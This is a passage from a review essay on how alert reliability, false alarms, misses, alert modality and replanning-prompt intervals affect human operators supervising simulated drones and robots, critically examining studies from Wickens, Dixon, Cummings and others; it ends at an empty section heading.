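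In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recruited 39 student pilots, although their statistics imply that the main analyses covered about 30. On each leg of the mission, the pilot flew to a set of coordinates, circled the target there and zoomed in with the camera to answer a question, for instance about weapons beside a building. The pilot also searched the camera image for small camouflaged targets on the way and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds, and some came while the pilot was inspecting a target.

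One group had no alert and had to notice failures unaided, while another had a perfect alert that sounded at every failure. The other two groups had alerts that the researchers called 60% reliable, based on four errors for ten failures. The false-alarm-prone alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure. The miss-prone alert missed three failures and gave one false alarm. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect, but not how many errors there would be.

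| | No alert | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of gaze on the camera image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
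| Share of gaze on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

When pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure. All three alerts, however error-prone, cut the response time from about seven seconds to two or three.

Busy pilots did worse with either imperfect alert than with no alert. Those with the false-alarm-prone alert noticed only 42% of failures, even though the alert missed just one in ten. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, almost as long as pilots who had no alert. Psychologists call this weaker response to an alert that often gives false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

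When the miss-prone alert sounded, pilots looked at the gauges within about four seconds, as quickly as those with the perfect alert. This was reasonable, because the alert was nearly always right. But they couldn't rely on it to sound every time, so they spent more time on the gauges and less on the camera image than pilots with no alert. They also found the fewest camouflaged targets.

The evidence about camouflaged targets is weak because the difference between the groups only approached significance (*p* = 0.10). The difference between the two imperfect alerts in how much pilots looked at the camera image also only approached significance (*p* = 0.06). The evidence about system failures is much stronger, although each pilot faced only a few failures while busy.

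Wickens and colleagues also tried to separate delays in looking from delays in deciding. Compared with the perfect alert, the false-alarm-prone one delayed the first look by 11.5 seconds and the response by 18.5. They inferred that pilots spent the difference, about seven seconds, checking whether the alert was true. This estimate is rough because the two measures must cover different sets of failures. Pilots with no alert apparently responded after 11.5 seconds but first looked after 19, which would be impossible if the sets were the same.

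### Do false alarms also spoil the silence?

The theory behind these experiments came from Meyer, who in 2001 distinguished compliance with alerts from reliance on their silence. It seems logical that false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. Operators can ignore the gauges until an alert sounds if it never misses a failure, even if it often gives false alarms. An alert that never gives false alarms should get an immediate response every time it sounds, even if it misses many failures.

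Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found roughly this pattern in two experiments with 32 and 24 people flying the simulated drone. With unreliable alerts, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent". However, there were already hints of some overlap in the eye-tracking study. Although the false-alarm-prone alert announced nearly every failure, pilots using it looked at the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect alert, and almost as much as those with no alert.

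*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a report that became a journal article in 2007, gave a clearer answer because it included more errors and measured attention more finely. Its experiment did not involve a drone. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a stated range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The ball was likely to drift whenever a student attended to the gauge, so tracking error showed how much attention the gauge was taking.

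Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. The false-alarm-prone aid signalled all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone aid signalled only 8 of the 40 failures and never sounded in a normal trial. Both aids were therefore correct in 48 of the 80 trials (60%).

| | No aid | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
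|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Students' sensitivity to failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

(The report's text gives the first two tracking figures the other way round while describing the perfect aid as better, so it seems to have swapped them.)

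As the theory predicted, students with an aid that sometimes missed failures tracked the ball less well because they were watching the gauge, but they reacted to true alerts as fast as students with a perfect aid. Watching the gauge also let them catch 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

False alarms affected both compliance and reliance on silence, so the two are not fully independent. Students took four times as long to react to a true alert as they did with the perfect aid, and they wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alerts. They also tracked badly before any alert sounded, when they had no need to look at the gauge, and in trials where nothing went wrong and the aid stayed silent throughout.

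In the report, false alarms were clearly worse than misses on the gauge task, for both speed and accuracy. On the tracking task, the difference between the two imperfect aids was not significant, so false alarms were at least as harmful as misses but not demonstrably more so.

Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why people might stop relying on the aid's silence, even when they could safely do so. Frequent sounds may break their concentration. False alarms are conspicuous and annoying, so people may conclude that the aid is bad in general without distinguishing its types of error. Or they may look at the gauge in advance, to be ready to judge the next alert. The third explanation seems plausible here, because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, which gave people good reason to prepare for an alert. An operator who gets three alerts an hour has much less reason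 to prepare, so the loss of reliance on silence may be smaller in real surveillance.

Students in the experiment also learned after every trial whether they had been right. Surveillance operators seldom get such feedback. An operator can discover a false alert by looking at the picture and finding a rock, but may never learn of a missed target. Operators could therefore lose trust in a system that raises false alarms, while those whose system misses targets continue to assume that no alert means no target.

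Operators need to know about targets as well as failures of the drone itself. In Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, an aid searched for military targets alongside the person flying the simulated drone. According to the summary by Dixon and colleagues, the aid's false alarms disrupted the other tasks at least as much as its misses did.

The same laboratory then found a case where more false alarms helped. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots in the first experiment used an alert with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Another twelve in the second used one with four false alarms for every miss. Pilots in the second experiment tracked better (an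 average error of 245 against 274) and were far better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (*d′* of 3.38 against 1.89). They responded about a second slower, but only when tracking was easy.

The error counts may explain why this result differs. In its simple on-off form, the first alert missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms in 80 events. The second missed 4 and raised 16. The share of alerts that were correct fell only from 78% to about 72%, while misses fell by more than half. In the ball-tracking experiment, only 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were correct. A modest increase in false alarms may be worth accepting to reduce misses, as long as most alerts are still correct.

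Even so, this doesn't fully account for the pilots' large gain in accuracy, which Wickens and Colcombe could not explain. The study compared two separate groups of twelve, so chance differences between them may have contributed. Wickens and Colcombe recommend a low alert threshold but warn against extending the result to rare events, where fewer than half the alerts may be true.

### The 70% rule of thumb

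In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments. They put the break-even point at about 70% reliability, below which people would do better without the aid.

This figure is useful to designers but not very precise. The 60% reliable aids above fit it, at least for busy people. However, Wickens and Colcombe, drawing on the same synthesis, give about 75%. McCarley and Wickens, citing earlier versions of the work, give about 80% and say even that is far from absolute, because it depends on the type of task and its priority. Workload also matters. In the 2005 simulation, pilots responded faster with a 60% reliable alert when they had time to spare and did worse with it when they were busy.

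The figure also doesn't account for which errors an aid makes. Both alerts in the traffic experiments were about 75% reliable, yet pilots performed very differently with them. Wickens and Colcombe also note that people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore its advice.

The main difficulty in applying the 70% break-even point to surveillance is that reliability here means the percentage of correct judgements. Half the trials in the ball-tracking experiment contained a failure, so a detector that never gave an alert could not score well. When 2% of scenes contain targets, all three thresholds in the earlier table give at least 90% accuracy, but five out of six alerts at the lenient threshold are false. Operators can therefore learn to ignore an aid even when its accuracy is far above the break-even point.

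High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that people will use a detector well. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which an aid with a *d′* of 3, about the same as the detector in the table, gave people its answer and an estimate of its certainty. People's performance with the aid was close to that of the least efficient mathematical models of how two sources of information can be combined, and they combined the information much less efficiently than pairs of human colleagues. They mostly gave the aid too little weight. Improving the detector further would help less if operators continued to discount it.

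### When operators stop responding

The rule for raising an alert looks less convincing after these experiments because it assumes that earlier alerts don't affect how the operator responds to the current one. If false alerts make people ignore later ones, the rule leaves out part of the harm a false alert does.

Suppose that operators act on 70% of alerts with the middle threshold, where most alerts are false, and on 90% with the strict one, where most are true. These percentages are invented for illustration. The middle threshold still flags 18 of the 20 targets, but operators act on only 12.6 and lose 7.4 of the 20. The strict threshold flags only 14.5, but operators find more targets with it, acting on 13.1 and losing 6.9. If each lost target counts as 20 interruptions and each alert as one, even when ignored, the total is now equivalent to about 215 interruptions for the middle threshold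 and 163 for the strict one.

One can extend the rule to allow for this. If *q* is the probability that the operator acts on an alert, and *D* is the future loss that each false alert causes by making the operator less responsive, the software should raise an alert when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *D*.

With *q* at 70% and *D* at zero, the 5% threshold rises to about 7%. If each false alert also does as much future damage as one interruption, the threshold rises to about 13%. The Illinois experiments indicate that *D* is above zero but don't measure its size, which will vary between operators and missions. To set the threshold well, a designer would have to watch how operators respond to real alerts over several weeks and adjust the threshold, because testing the detector alone doesn't measure *q* or *D*.

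Software can also grade its alerts by how likely a target is, instead of using a single threshold. Graded alerts brought no general benefit in the traffic experiments and sometimes made tracking worse. But *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation* (Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, 2009) found that 100 students in a simple drone simulation made their most accurate decisions with graded alerts.

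### Telling operators how often the alert is wrong

If operators lose confidence in an alert because its errors surprise them, telling them in advance how many errors to expect might help. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this with 70 adults, aged about 20 on average and new to the task, who looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. These images differ a good deal from aerial video, but the task of checking boxes that software draws around suspicious shapes is similar.

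Participants worked through 100 images with each of two software settings, and half of the images contained a mine. One setting raised false alarms on 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines. The other raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Both settings were therefore right 83% of the time and had a *d′* of about 2. The researchers told half the participants which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

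Informed participants trusted the software more (*p* = 0.04), though the effect was modest. Trust didn't differ between the two settings. This fits the idea that people judge an aid by how often it is wrong overall, but participants received no feedback on their answers, and novices may not have recognised the false alarms.

Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more false alarms, while informed participants barely changed. Knocton and colleagues consider the informed group's response better because mines were equally common throughout, so the software's setting was no reason to report more of them.

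Explaining the software's error rate raised participants' trust in it but did not make them significantly better at finding mines. The software itself didn't help much either. Participants were right about 81% of the time with one setting and 82% with the other, compared with 84% in an unaided block they completed after some practice. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with the high-false-alarm setting than in the unaided block.

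The script that participants heard may also have distorted the result. It described the false-alarm rate as a share of all images rather than of the empty ones, which doubled the apparent number of false alarms. The wording printed in the paper also appears to say that the setting with more false alarms might detect fewer mines, when it actually detected more. If participants heard that wording, it could explain why the informed group didn't become more willing to report mines.

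The mistake with percentages is easy to make and shows a problem with the false-alarm rate itself, which does not tell an operator who has just received an alert how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, 87% of alerts were right with the low setting and 79% with the high one. If only 2% of the images had contained a mine, as in the earlier example, the same software would have been right in about 12% and 7% of its alerts, but its false-alarm rates would still have been 12% and 24%. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people the share of alerts that are right. That seems the better figure to give surveillance crews, provided somebody updates it as targets become more or less common.

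Trained people may react to alerts differently from students, and fatigue may change their reactions. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 military personnel formally trained to search sonar images for threats. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours, during which they did one session without software that highlighted possible targets and three with it. The software worked the same way each time.

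As people grew tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but they trusted it less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This is another case in which trust and performance did not change together. The steady accuracy doesn't show that the software protected people from fatigue, because the only unaided session took place while they were still alert. The effect of tiredness on trust also can't be separated from the effect of seeing the same errors repeatedly.

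In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) had 131 people carry out a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. Their accuracy fell as the mission went on, particularly when the automation was less reliable, and on one task they also came to rely on the automation less. An operator's likelihood of acting on an alert may therefore change during a shift, so an alert threshold that suits the first half-hour could be wrong for the third hour.

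## Explicit alerts for people supervising several drones

The alerts in those experiments were often wrong. An alert that is always right can also cause problems, because people may stop watching whatever it monitors. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) at Aalborg University in Denmark examined how explicit warnings change the way novices supervise a group of robots.

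### Novices with a list of warnings

The robots were markers on a map that moved slowly along winding routes, like those of a drone that photographs a field strip by strip. Every five seconds the program picked a robot at random and sent it off its route at a 15-degree angle. Six seconds later the robot either turned back by itself or stopped until someone rescued it. Participants could step in at any time by selecting the robot in a list beside the map and clicking a point on its route. Each robot earned them ten points a second while it was on its route, five while it strayed and none once it had stopped.

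Bahodi and colleagues recruited 22 people, mostly students, and excluded one who chose to watch the robots without intervening. Each participant completed four sessions of two and a half minutes, with three or six robots and with or without warnings. The warning was an orange icon that appeared in the list beside any robot that had left its route. Without it, participants had to spot the deviation on the map.

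| Average change with warnings | 3 robots | 6 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Times a robot stopped | 0.5 fewer | 1.5 fewer |
| Total time robots spent off their routes | 8.7 s less | 19.7 s less |
| Time to correct a straying robot | 1.0 s faster | 2.1 s faster |

All three differences were statistically significant with six robots, but only the faster correction was significant with three, probably because a person can scan three markers quickly without help. With six robots and no warnings, participants were slow enough that a median of 18% of the straying robots turned back before anyone reached them, compared with a median of zero in the other conditions.

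With six robots, warnings added about 172 points, roughly 2% of the 9,000 the robots could have earned. The gain was small because a straying robot lost only half its points for a few seconds. The same reduction in stops would matter far more in a mission where a stopped drone crashes.

Participants rated their mental load lower with warnings and found it less exhausting to locate the information they needed. Two thirds said no session had been unmanageable. One participant thought having warnings mattered more than the number of robots.

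The evidence on trust is more limited, because participants rated how capable the robots seemed, not how much they trusted them. They gave higher ratings when there were six robots than when there were three, and Bahodi and colleagues report no significant effect of warnings on the ratings. The higher ratings were probably due to the fault rate, which was one every five seconds however many robots there were. Each robot in a group of six therefore went astray half as often as each robot in a group of three.

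In interviews, 17 of the 21 participants said they had tried to correct straying robots themselves instead of waiting. Bahodi and colleagues interpreted this as distrust, and some participants did become wary of a robot that had failed more than once. But correcting a robot promptly earned more points and removed the risk that it would stop, so even someone who trusted the robots had good reason to step in.

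### Understanding faults or waiting for alerts

More than half the participants said that, with warnings on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One began by watching the robots but soon found it easier to watch for warning signs. Another lost sight of the other robots while dealing with a warning, and would return to the list to find that a different one had strayed. Six people preferred the map even when warnings were available.

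Bahodi and colleagues conclude that warnings can weaken situation awareness. The interviews make this plausible, but the experiment didn't measure situation awareness. The researchers didn't freeze the simulation to ask participants where the robots were, or record where participants looked.

The experiment also gave novices very little to understand. The robots strayed at random, always by the same angle, and participants had no way to tell which would recover. Watching the list was a good strategy, and they found it within minutes. A real drone, by contrast, strays because of wind, a weak signal or a failing sensor, and an operator who knows the cause can often guess what will happen next.

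Many of the novices learned to wait for alerts, but the faults in the study had no causes for them to learn, so it can't show whether they would have learned about faults that did. A better test would use faults with causes, train one group with warnings and another without, and then test both without warnings. If the group trained with warnings did worse, its members would have relied on the warnings instead of learning about the faults.

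Waiting for alerts works well as long as they never fail. In this simulation the program that sent a robot astray also displayed the icon, so presumably no warning was ever false or missing, and the Aalborg novices had no reason to monitor the robots themselves. Real detectors miss targets and raise false alarms. In the ball-tracking experiment, people whose aid missed failures went back to watching the gauge themselves.

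Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map so that they would not have to look back and forth between the map and the list. Bahodi and colleagues agree that designers should avoid separating the two, and add that good monitoring should not take noticeably more effort than bad monitoring. Software could also hold back a cue until the operator's eye movements show they have missed something.

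Splitting messages between several places causes a similar problem. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system that originally showed drone alerts in one tab and messages from an advising program in another. Most operators found this less convenient because there were so many alerts, so the designers put both in one list, using different colours.

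### How much an alert should explain

An orange icon shows that something is wrong but not what. A 2023 student thesis at Aalborg looked at whether more detailed alerts help people search for a missing person. Eight men, five of them from Denmark's emergency management agency, responded to alerts from five simulated drones. Each alert showed a photograph with a box around an object, and the participants could mark the object for inspection or ignore it. In half the sessions, the alerts also gave the object's type and colours and a confidence score.

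All eight participants preferred the detailed alerts, but these did not make them significantly faster or more accurate. With them, participants may have overlooked more objects that deserved inspection (*p* = 0.052). The study had so few participants that it could also easily have missed a benefit.

The thesis also raises a concern about over-trust. Some participants relied heavily on the confidence score when deciding what to inspect, although it showed only the software's confidence that an object was, say, clothing, and not whether the clothing belonged to the missing person. A score of 95% beside a red jacket is no reason to send searchers if the missing person wore black. However, the evidence for over-trust comes from participants' comments and ratings, and the students had set both the scores and the correct answers by hand. A score for how well the object matched the missing person's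 description would at least be relevant to the searchers' decision.

Explanations may be more useful when an operator has to take over a drone in trouble. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this online with 400 people, who did not need experience with drones. Each person watched ten videos of a simulated drone running into difficulty, and after each one had seven seconds to choose one of six responses, such as descending or landing.

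People who heard only beeps chose correctly 48.7% of the time. When the display also highlighted the relevant readings, the figure was 51.3%. It rose to 57.3% when a voice explained the problem as well, for instance that the drone was flying very high in strong wind. Shortening the spoken sentences to a few words made people neither faster nor more accurate.

Even with speech, people got more than 40% of decisions wrong. In 5 of the 20 scenarios, the extra information tended to lead them to a wrong answer. When the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle lay ahead, many chose to land, although an icon showed that landing there was impossible. The alert had drawn attention to the damage but not to that icon. Gundappa and colleagues left these scenarios out of their later statistical tests, so the tests mostly cover cases where noticing the problem was enough to solve it. A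 surveillance operator often needs to know what the drone can still do as well as what has failed.

### Beeps and continuous sounds

The rule for when to raise an alert used a single number, *C*, for how much an interruption disrupts the operator. In practice, this depends on the signal. A beep takes a moment of attention, while a continuous sound takes a little constantly, even when nothing is wrong. One signal can also make another harder to notice.

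Graham and Cummings (2007) compared the two kinds of sound at MIT in *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*. They tested 44 military personnel and analysed the results of 39. Each person supervised one simulated drone in one session and four in another, while listening for a code word on the radio. Both sessions had the same number of problems, in which a drone drifted off course or headwinds made it late for a target.

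Drift and lateness could each be signalled by a single short beep or a continuous sound, and each participant heard one of the four combinations. The continuous sound for drift was a pulsing noise that became slower and deeper as the drone moved further off course. The one for lateness was a chord that was major while the drone was on time. If the drone was going to be late, the chord turned minor or dissonant, depending on the target's importance, until the problem was resolved.

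| Signal for drift | Signal for lateness | Response to drift | Response to lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep | Beep | Slower | Faster |
| Beep | Continuous | Slower | Faster |
| Continuous | Beep | Faster | Slower |
| Continuous | Continuous | Faster | Faster |

People responded faster to drift when they heard the continuous sound (*p* = 0.01). Part of the advantage may come from timing, because the sound changed as soon as a drone began to drift, but the beep came only after the drone had left its planned line. One participant reported seeing a drone drift and then waiting for the beep as confirmation.

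The continuous drift noise also seems to have masked the beep for lateness. That beep lasted about 18 milliseconds, and people responded to it most slowly when the noise was playing. The chord didn't have this problem because it continued until someone dealt with the late drone. The evidence for masking is only suggestive, because the separate comparisons with the other three combinations were borderline (*p* = 0.05 to 0.08). Graham and Cummings got a much clearer result by pooling those three, but they did so after seeing the pattern.

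Masking slowed people's responses, but they still responded to every late arrival, probably because the screen also marked it in red. An operator looking at camera footage instead of the schedule would not have had that visual cue.

Workload ratings and the number of missed radio calls did not differ significantly between the four combinations, but many participants, including Air Force pilots, said they would not want to listen to constant noise for hours every day. Some called it fatiguing or overwhelming. The sessions lasted half an hour, too short to show whether people would get used to the sound or start to ignore it.

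The analysis also left out an officer with tinnitus and hearing loss who couldn't tell slight drift from severe drift by ear. Leaving the officer out was reasonable for comparing the sounds, but a control station also has to work for operators with impaired hearing.

Most participants said they relied mainly on the sound and did not check the screen for drift until they heard an alert. They had served for almost six years on average, so the habit that Bahodi and colleagues found in students is not limited to novices.

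### Signals people can feel

Alerts delivered by touch don't compete with radio calls and other sounds. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) reports a pilot study of such alerts in the same simulated mission with four drones. It had 13 participants, most of them members of the laboratory, and the analysis covered 12.

A wristband buzzed to signal drift. In one session it buzzed throughout, more often and with more motors as a drone moved further off course. In the other it buzzed only when a drone was 10 degrees off course. An inflatable vest signalled lateness, either by staying inflated until the participant responded or by inflating for two seconds.

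Participants responded to drift about 2.5 seconds faster with the continuous buzzing (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 3.7 seconds). They responded to lateness 1.7 seconds faster with the brief squeeze. Donmez and colleagues conclude that continuous signals suit conditions that change gradually, such as drift, and brief ones suit events that either happen or don't.

The wristband result is fairly convincing for such a small study, but the vest result is not. The vest's brief squeeze always filled all eight air pockets, while the lasting one filled only four for a low-priority target, so the brief signal was often stronger. Donmez and colleagues also removed five very slow responses of 34 to 42 seconds, four of them to the brief signal. By a rough calculation, keeping them would have made responses to the brief signal slower on average than responses to the lasting one.

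The equipment may have caused some of those delays, as the vest sometimes inflated slowly and one participant said it had once failed to inflate. But a person who doesn't feel a brief signal gets no second chance to notice it, so leaving out the slowest responses may hide the main disadvantage of a brief signal.

Most participants preferred the wristband that buzzed only at the threshold, and some believed the continuous buzzing had slowed them down, although participants responded faster with it on average. The study had no session without touch signals, so it can't show how much either version helped compared with the screen alone.

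Touch can also show where a hazard is. In the vibrating-vest experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants completed some trials with the screens switched off. When monitoring the drone, they rated their own awareness at an average of 16.0 with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether the screens were on or off.

Participants rated their understanding significantly higher than with the screens alone only when they had both the vest and the screens, so the results don't show that operators can do without the screens. The vest gave participants the direction of each hazard, which they would otherwise have had to work out from four camera views. They also reported how many hazards they had noticed and where, but the paper compares only their ratings, not the accuracy of these reports.

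In early trials, sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard but confused people when several approached, so Wang and colleagues switched to vibrations at separate points on the body.

### What pilots ask for

Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, asked drone pilots in Germany to design their own alerts. They first collected 154 descriptions of emergencies from 55 pilots, and 56 of those descriptions involved a collision. Eight pilots then designed alerts for four emergencies: a tree in the way, a bird in the way, a crosswind pushing the drone out of range, and a battery losing power in the cold.

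The pilots worked with a printed picture of a control-room screen that showed video from nine drones beside a map. They could draw on paper, play sounds, type messages to be spoken aloud and try vibrations on a watch. All 32 designs combined visual and audible signals, and 22 added vibration. Beeps appeared in 23 designs and speech in 19. All eight pilots wanted the signal to become stronger as the danger grew, for example through louder beeps or a change from green to red. One suggested adding vibration if the operator hadn't reacted after about ten seconds, which would help if they had missed a brief signal.

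The pilots were stating preferences and did not have to respond to the alerts. They also considered one emergency at a time, so they never experienced two alerts at once. With nine drones, a spoken warning about a battery could mask the beep for an approaching bird, much as the drift noise seems to have masked the beep at MIT. Most of the pilots in the larger survey had never flown several drones at once, so they probably had little experience of this problem.

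The performance experiments support some of these wishes better than others. The results from Gundappa and colleagues support combining speech with visual cues, at least for novices with one drone. No experiment here compared the pilots' combination of all three signals (sight, sound and vibration) with a simpler alert. The wristband results show that people can prefer the signal they perform worse with, and the Aalborg thesis shows that they can unanimously like extra detail without performing measurably better.

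Preferences still matter, because operators may switch off or ignore a signal that annoys them, even if it works well in a half-hour test. Donmez and colleagues suggest a wristband that stays still until a drone has drifted past a threshold, then buzzes more strongly the further the drone drifts. This would fit the German pilots' wish for signals that grow with the danger and spare operators the constant buzzing. But it would also remove early information about small deviations, and that information may be why people responded faster to the continuous signal.

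## How often the machine should prompt the operator to replan

Planning software can produce a new schedule for a group of vehicles every few seconds, each perhaps slightly better than the last, so the designer has to choose how often the operator should look at one. With warnings about a drifting drone or a fading battery, the event determines the timing, and the designer mostly decides how to report it. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested different prompting intervals at MIT in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*.

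### One operator, one planner and four vehicles

In the simulation that Hart (2010) describes in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, one person supervised three drones, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat. Together the vehicles searched an area for hidden, moving targets, kept track of those that were hostile or unknown, and destroyed the hostile ones.

The vehicles steered themselves. The operator approved a list of tasks rather than commanding individual vehicles, and the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves and could later swap them without the operator's approval. The operator also marked places to search, labelled each target, answered messages from a command centre and approved every weapon launch. To keep labelling simple, targets were shown as symbols on a map, so the operator didn't have to interpret video.

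At set intervals, if the planner had a schedule it rated better than the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the current schedule with the proposed one. The operator could accept the proposal, reject it or try to improve it by dragging in a task the planner had left out. The planner then showed whether the task would fit and which others it would push out. The operator could also open this screen at any time without a prompt.

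This was management by consent, with a safe default. If the operator ignored a prompt, the vehicles kept following the last approved plan, and the only drawback was that the plan slowly went out of date.

### Why 30 seconds was too short

Thirty-three people each completed three ten-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds, one every 45 and one every 120, in an order that varied from person to person. The researchers measured workload as busy time, the share of the mission that people spent replanning, labelling targets, creating searches, approving strikes or answering messages. Time spent only watching the map did not count.

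Cummings and colleagues found that rapid replanning could make operators very busy and that the vehicles then achieved less. Hart reported that 45 seconds gave the best performance of the three prompting intervals.

Prompts every 30 seconds are hard to keep up with. If an operator took a hypothetical 10 seconds to review a schedule and another 5 to resume the interrupted task, responding to the prompts would take up half of the operator's time.

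| Interval | Prompts in ten minutes | Time spent on reviews | Reviews plus picking up the task | Average age of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 20 | 33% | 50% | 15 s |
| 45 s | 13 | 22% | 33% | 23 s |
| 120 s | 5 | 8% | 13% | 60 s |

When the machine prompts the operator to replan every 30 seconds, half the mission passes before the operator has labelled a single target. Each mission had only ten targets, so there would be two prompts for every new target, and many of the proposed schedules could hardly have made a difference.

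The last column shows the price of asking less often. Let *r* be the length of a review in seconds and *T* the interval between reviews. Suppose also that an outdated plan does more harm the older it gets, with the harm growing at a steady rate *s*. Counting the harm in seconds of the operator's time, the average loss per second is

*r* / *T* + *s* × *T* / 2,

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*r* / *s*). If a review takes four times as long, the best interval only doubles. If the situation changes four times as fast, the best interval halves. The 45-second result therefore belongs to one fast simulated mission, and a slow patrol would call for a much longer interval.

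### People who followed the prompts

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report that at least a third of the operators ignored the set intervals and replanned when they saw fit. About 35% said the planner frustrated them, but the paper doesn't specify whether these were the same people. Operators who worked with the planner's prompts performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them.

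Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators who ignore the prompts and replan rapidly on their own increase their workload and limit the vehicles' performance. They may be right, because every extra review takes time from finding targets, and a new plan can pull a vehicle away from a target it is following.

But the researchers assigned only the intervals. The operators decided whether to follow them, and those who did may already have been better operators. People with video-game experience tended to work with the planner more and performed better, while people with a low opinion of drones did worse. Someone who is quick with a busy screen can find time to answer prompts and would probably score well anyway. Poor performance could also have caused operators to depart from the intervals, if people who were falling behind missed the prompts and then replanned in a hurry to catch up.

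An experiment could test whether following the rhythm of the prompts helps by locking the replan button between prompts for a randomly chosen half of the participants. Random assignment would tend to balance skill between the groups, so if following the rhythm does help, the group with the locked button should do better on average.

### Letting operators set the interval

Clare and colleagues tried a gentler remedy by letting operators choose how often they were prompted to replan. Twenty-nine people each did three 15-minute missions in the same simulation, with prompts initially set to appear every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could change the interval to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off.

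Operators used the dial to adjust the interval between prompts in 54 of the 87 missions, most often when the interval started at 120 seconds. The starting value strongly influenced the intervals they used. The median interval over the whole mission was 30 seconds when prompts started at 30 seconds, and 93 seconds when they started at 120.

The starting interval had no significant effect on how often people replanned (*p* = 0.47) or on how busy they were (*p* = 0.32). Clare and colleagues take this to mean the dial let people regulate their own workload. However, their test treated the 87 missions as if 87 different people had done them, which makes differences within the same person harder to detect.

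Performance did depend on the starting interval. People found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the interval started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. This is puzzling if people replanned equally often and were equally busy. Perhaps the green button and the sound distracted them even when they didn't respond. The missions may also have differed in difficulty. Clare and colleagues describe them as similar but don't report whether each one appeared equally often with each starting interval. If a harder mission came up more often with the 30-second start, that could explain part of the result.

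The experiment with the dial also gives weak evidence that following the prompts was not what made the earlier operators perform well. Clare and colleagues believe that people were more likely to follow prompts they had set themselves, although the correlation between the chosen interval and the actual one was only 0.33. If following the prompts improved performance, the dial would probably have brought some gain, but it brought none overall. The evidence is weak because the two experiments had missions of different lengths and the dial itself took some attention.

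The best replanning interval depends on the mission's purpose. Maere, Clare and Cummings also let operators adjust the interval in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, and found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. A surveillance crew, whose main job is to keep targets in view, should probably replan less often than a strike crew.

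In the 2010 experiment, at the slow setting of one prompt every 120 seconds, even the operators who reliably answered prompts replanned more often than they were prompted to. Clare and colleagues suspect that the operators were bored. Two minutes is a very short time to get bored, and real patrols last for many hours.

### Four quiet hours

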